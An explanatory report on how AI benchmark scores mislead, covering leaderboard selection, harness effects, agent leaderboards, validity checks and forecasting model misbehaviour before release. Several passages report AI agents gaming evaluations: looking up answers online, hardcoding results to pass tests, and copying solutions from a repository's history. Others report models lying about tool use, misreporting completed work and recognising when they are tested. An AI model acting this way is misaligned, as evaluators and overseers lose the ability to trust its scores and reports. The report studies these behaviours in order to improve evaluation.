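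The size of the benefit from testing private versions is in dispute. Singh and colleagues describe their simulations inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points once a model has 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

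The two sides seem to be measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points are the part of the gain that comes from luck, which disappears with new votes. The simulated versions also differed in how well they suited Arena's voters, and that advantage remains when the new votes come from the same voters. LMArena regards that advantage as a real improvement and says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Whether it is a real improvement depends on how closely Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model.

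Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. However, a model could get better at conversation without knowing more facts. LMArena points out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that the leaderboard score would rise as much.

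Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy dated April 30, Arena marks the score of a model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But another version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions privately, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for the publication of every score.

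### Leads too small to count

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many it could have tried before its lead stopped being good evidence. That number is higher when the versions are similar. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them inflates the best score only as much as testing 5 to 19 unrelated models would, depending on how similar the versions are.

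They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed sets of questions. Of 394 leads over the next model from another provider, 391 were too small to rule out chance even if nobody had tested any hidden versions. Under their main assumptions, the top model's lead was large enough to rule out chance with about 13 to 17 hidden versions, but not with 27. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead was large enough even with 27 hidden versions.

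Ordinary noise was therefore a bigger problem than hidden selection in most of these comparisons. This result applies to neighbouring models in the ranking and provides little evidence about models that are far apart.

### One model, several scores

An agent's score also depends on its harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were less than one point apart on that benchmark in late 2025. The relative effect was even larger for GPT-4, which OpenAI noted in 2024 had solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of a smaller set of SWE-bench problems, depending on the harness.

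A better harness can look like a better model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when the organization upgraded its harness in February 2026. Epoch AI reran key models and now leaves the older results off its default chart. If it had added new models to the old chart, readers would have mistaken gains from the harness for progress in the models.

A model's score can also depend on which company runs it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI data showing that GLM-4.6, another open-weight model, scored around 80% on the science test GPQA-Diamond through some companies' services and below 40% through others. Some services cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted refused requests as failures in this experiment.

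Some differences in set-up affect scores much less. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs. Varying the prompt wording and the randomness of the answers moved one model's score between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be chance on a test of 198 questions. The large effects are mostly on agent benchmarks, where the harness determines which tools the model has.

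No harness suits every purpose. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and the leading commercial products for measuring the best that agents can do. If a company tunes a harness to a benchmark, part of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark, but people who use the same harness at work may also get some of the benefit.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to make agents' scores easier to compare. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

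The results show why a single ranking of models can mislead. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one harness would have favoured one company's models.

The agents' cost varied far more than their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 2024, *AI Agents That Matter* had already reported that simple baselines could match expensive agents. A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

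Kapoor and colleagues also used AI models to search the transcripts of agents' runs and checked a sample of the findings by hand. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

In other transcripts, some agents made mistakes more serious than their scores reflected, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks typically give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details, although the difference would matter greatly to a customer.

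The transcripts also exposed faults in the evaluation. One harness supplied with τ-bench gave agents examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they then discarded. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. They would have failed some of those tasks anyway, so the obstacles didn't cause all of these failures.

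### Acting on a faulty score

Safety decisions can go wrong when a score is too low as well as when it is too high. OpenAI uses benchmark results in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities. In 2024, SWE-bench was one of several tests it used to judge whether a model had reached "medium" risk for acting autonomously. OpenAI then found that the benchmark understated what models could do, an error that could let a model cross a risk threshold without anyone noticing.

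In July 2026 OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and affect research priorities. The warning is credible because OpenAI uses scores from these evaluations, but it isn't evidence that a flawed score led to a wrong decision. Neither announcement identifies a model whose risk level OpenAI misjudged for this reason.

Evidence that a benchmark ranks models correctly is also less reassuring for safety decisions than for an engineer choosing between methods, because a risk threshold depends on how capable a model is, not on how it ranks against others. If a test understates every model's capability by the same amount, the ranking will be correct but the safety decision may still be wrong.

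The clearest documented mistakes were in the choice of benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and that CAIS had also adopted the faulty benchmark for a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety. Both organisations had sensible reasons to stop using SWE-bench Verified.

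Misleading scores also had consequences inside Meta. Yann LeCun, who was leaving the company after more than a decade, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. He said Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in those involved and sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation. The Decoder reports the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This is one person's account, and it describes how Zuckerberg reacted to learning that the scores were misleading, not a decision he based on them.

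Scores can also influence people before anyone has checked them. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, drew a lot of attention in early 2026 by beating much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that its test environment contained the project's later history, and the model had copied solutions from it. The Decoder describes the attention but doesn't mention any company that bought or adopted the model because of its score.

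Evidence about buyers is similarly thin. Microsoft's article describes managers who switch a whole team to the top model on a leaderboard. The team's existing instructions then stop working, and nobody connects the problem to the switch. The article names no company where this happened. It advises first trying the candidate models on five to ten of the team's own common tasks, which would take little effort compared with the trouble of a bad switch.

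Government evaluators have found errors in their own results too. In its past Cybench runs, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a challenge with an answer from the internet, and one of o3 doing so. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, say that such evaluations can inform decisions about AI use, but they don't link these errors to any decision. California's disengagement reports show that a regulator asked for a poor measure, but they don't show that it issued a permit because of that measure.

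### Lost research time

There is plenty of evidence that scores are inflated, but estimates of how much research time has been lost as a result are mostly guesswork. Singh and colleagues argue that an unrepresentative leaderboard can lead researchers towards less useful work, but they don't measure how often this happens. Researchers may well have wasted some effort on nuScenes, where a planner without cameras could match the leaders, and on LIBERO, where a robot could succeed by memorising movements. But some methods developed on those benchmarks may have been useful elsewhere.

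Estimating the loss from a misleading score would require finding out which projects a laboratory started or dropped because of the score, and what it would have done with a more accurate one. No study seems to have done this.

The loss from relying on scores may be smaller than the errors in them. Large differences between models often remain when the test changes, as they did when researchers replaced ImageNet's pictures. When two models are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. In the example with 27 versions, the winner's score overstates its advantage in ability by about 3.3 points. The winner is still 2.7 points better than average, while a developer who could see ability directly would pick a version 4 points better than average, so relying on the score loses only 1.3 points of ability.

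The loss could grow if developers kept selecting on the same test. Suppose a developer repeats the selection ten times, each time making 27 new versions of the previous winner that vary as much as before. The score would rise by about 54 points, but ability by only 27. Luck adds almost nothing to the total because each round of testing replaces it, but test-specific gains accumulate. Most of those gains would be useless on a different test.

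## Checking that a benchmark predicts performance in use

To find out how much of a gain is specific to a test, researchers have to compare its scores with results from elsewhere, which is only informative if they have built the test carefully. Suppose a company wants to test agents that read sensor data from its cooling machines and decide which ones need repair. It could check the test's validity in five steps:

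1. *Define the ability.* "Maintenance skill" is too vague. "Given a month of sensor readings and repair records, name the machines that need a visit this week and say why" is specific enough to test.
2. *Sample tasks from the intended work.* The company draws tasks at random from the requests its engineers handled last year, and adds extra examples of rare but costly faults.
3. *Test the grader.* Engineers judge some attempts by hand, and the company compares their verdicts with the grader's. It also runs controls from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, such as an agent that does nothing.
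4. *Compare the scores with other measures.* Agents that do well should also do well on other tests of fault diagnosis (convergent validity). The link with unrelated tests, such as history questions, should be weaker (discriminant validity). Otherwise the test may only measure how good a model is in general.
5. *Check the scores against results at work.* The company writes down what the scores predict, puts several agents to work under supervision, and counts missed faults, false alarms and decisions that engineers overrule.

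Mistakes in the early steps can ruin a test. A US government evaluation of software for tracking news topics ended after three rounds, partly because its central concepts were vague, according to an OECD chapter by Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, an IBM-led paper by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), reports that the pass rate on PHMForge, a benchmark for industrial maintenance, was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors. The rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were as loosely worded as an operator's. The paper also warns about graders, since on 30 PHMForge tasks an AI judge had an agreement score of 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

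Comparing benchmark scores with results at work takes the most resources of any step because it requires many agents. If the correlation were 0.7 across ten agents, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.13 to 0.92. Researchers therefore often compare benchmark scores with a more realistic test instead, as NAVSIM's makers did with longer simulated drives. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes in use that the benchmarks are supposed to represent.

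### How many benchmark makers check validity

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks. They used a language model to help with the first screening, and 29 experts in machine learning and language processing then reviewed the 445 benchmarks that remained.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
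| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". In 12.3% of cases, the makers took all their tasks from data that was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it can't predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

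Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- Define the ability.
- Keep other demands, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose representative tasks.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the models' errors.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid.

They try these out on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics but would like more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. They also recommend keeping some questions secret, because models scored much lower on a new set of similar problems.

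The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it predates many of today's agent benchmarks. It also did not test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict performance better.

### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

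With scores from many tests, researchers can look for convergent and discriminant validity in all of them at once. A latent-factor model treats each score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus error:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one AI model's scores, $f$ is the model's level of each hidden ability, or factor, $L$ is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and $e$ is the error specific to each test. Researchers supply only the scores and choose the number of factors. The analysis then estimates $L$ and $f$ from how scores rise and fall together across models. If models that count objects well also tend to read dates well, but are no better than others at spotting sarcasm, the analysis will attribute counting and dates to one ability and sarcasm to another. Researchers then name the abilities by looking at the tests.

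Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. That factor was also correlated with model size, so it may mostly reflect the already known fact that larger models do better at nearly everything.

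Kearns therefore built a model in which size affects the abilities, and the abilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. This model replaced the large factor with three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to simple counting and reading of formulas, judgements about meaning, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns argues that including size showed the general factor to be an illusion. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term found almost the same three factors, so the curve probably accounts for most of the change.

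Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a new test. Kearns hid one of the 19 tests, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would score on the hidden test. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single test.

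Even a clear set of factors would not show that the tests are relevant to real work, because two tests can agree closely and still have no relation to success in a job. All 19 tests use contrived multiple-choice questions, so a habit that helps with such questions would look like an ability. A skill that none of the questions requires, such as noticing that a customer has left something out, could not appear in the results.

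In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in ordinary chats. They compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents situations designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.97, but this agreement is hard to interpret. It may mean that ordinary chats reveal dangerous tendencies, though Sheahan and Carroll warn that both scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up.

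### A competition with public and hidden tasks

Competition organisers can check a benchmark with fairly little effort by keeping some tasks hidden and comparing each entry's scores on the public and hidden tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In the planning track, teams improved how the agent planned its work. In the execution track, they kept the planning method fixed and improved how the agent carried out the plan. Everyone used the same language model, and the public and hidden rounds each had 11 tasks.

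| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The correlation of −0.13 comes from only 13 entries, although the competition had 149 registered teams. The 95% interval in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. The later paper calls the execution result only suggestive.

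Luck could explain much of it. Each task was worth about 9 points, and an agent either passed or failed. The public leader went from eight passes to five, while two other teams went from five to seven. If an agent has a 55% chance of passing each task, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{11}} \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if both rounds measured exactly the same ability, the expected correlation between them would be only about

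$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 15^2} \approx 0.31$$

With 13 entries, a correlation of −0.13 would not be very surprising. The planning entries faced similar noise, so their higher correlation suggests they differed more in ability.

The organisers also used each team's best public entry, which favours entries that were lucky in the public round. If that luck were the main cause, hidden scores should have fallen clearly in execution, as they did in planning. They fell by only 1.4 points on average, although easier hidden tasks could have masked a larger drop.

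The hidden tasks also covered types of equipment that were absent from the public round. Some agents may have worked well on the public equipment but not on the new types, which would be a weakness in the public ranking. The data can't separate this from luck, but running the same entries on many more tasks of both kinds could.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents partly by how well their positions hold up in three further tests. One uses new tasks of the same kind. Another uses a type of work left out of the original ranking, for example testing agents on hydraulic pumps after ranking them on chillers. The last rewords the tasks, so that "Chiller 6" might become "Unit-CHX-06". One of the paper's conditions for concluding that ordinary leaderboards mislead is a rank correlation below 0.85 in at least two of these tests.

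That threshold needs an allowance for noise. Under the assumptions above, two equally valid rounds would need about 140 tasks each for their expected correlation to reach 0.85. More tasks would not fix other faults, however. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that benchmark tasks are usually a convenience sample, so a longer test can give a more precise measure of the wrong thing. The proposed tests also rely only on the benchmark itself. Its makers haven't yet run them, and acknowledge having no data linking their rankings to results in use, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

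### What the remedies cost

Each of the main remedies removes a different fault.

| Remedy | Fault it removes | Main cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately written tasks | Leaked answers | Experts' writing time | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Regularly renewed tasks | Leaked answers and tuning to a fixed test | Continual writing and checking | Scores from different months are hard to compare |
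| Expert grading | Automatic graders that miss bad work or reject good work | Experts' time for every attempt | Experts disagree, and results come slowly |
| Field trials | Tasks and conditions unlike the real job | Months of staff time, and the agent's mistakes | Conditions are hard to control or repeat |
| Monitoring after release | Uses and failures that nobody foresaw | Reviewing private data | Users meet the faults first |

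If a coding benchmark's answers have leaked, the obvious remedy is to write new tasks. If the problem is that code passes the tests but maintainers would reject it, new tasks would not help, and experts need to grade the code. Neither new tasks nor expert grading can show whether the agent saves its users time.

It is hard to make a test realistic, easy to check, repeatable and secret at once. Real jobs often have many acceptable results, which a program can't easily judge. A fixed set of public tasks makes a test repeatable, but the answers can leak. Keeping the tasks secret prevents that, but then outsiders can't repeat the test. RoboArena gives up fixed scenes to get fresh, varied tasks.

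Messina and colleagues found part of this trade-off when they compared 36 AI benchmarks with eight evaluation campaigns run by the American and French measurement institutes. In these non-random samples, the campaigns were closer to real life, while the benchmarks were more often automatic, reliable and exactly reproducible.

Some benchmark makers try to combine realistic tasks with automatic grading. *AlphaEval* (2026) turned companies' own requirements into 94 tasks. The best system scored 64.4 out of 100, and results ranged from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research. A human resources department would therefore learn little from the overall score. Taking tasks from real companies makes a test more relevant, but it does not show that the scores predict how well agents will perform at those companies.

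Stopping a test early to save money can also make agents look weaker than they would be with a larger budget. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites hacking tests in which results kept improving until agents had used 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

A developer can combine these methods. It could run a cheap automatic test every day and use experts or a field trial every few months to check whether the test scores still predict expert judgments or field results.

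### A forecast checked after release

OpenAI has some of the clearest evidence that a remedy can improve prediction, although the evidence is about misbehaviour, not ability. The company had been testing new models on difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts stress-test a model but don't show how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can change their behaviour.

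Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a different method:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model wrote the next reply.
3. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast.
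4. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They also applied it to earlier releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The sample is small, but the comparison is useful because both methods started from real conversations and differed mainly in how they chose them. The new method sampled conversations at random, while the difficult prompts came from troublesome ones. Models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulated conversations as in real use.

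The new method did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases with large changes, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

The largest error involved a model misusing its search tool as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, including its tools. They estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

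Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecasts with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three. Errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as misreporting what the model had completed, as for other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and Sheahan and Carroll recommend building public collections of longer work with tools and checking them against private data.
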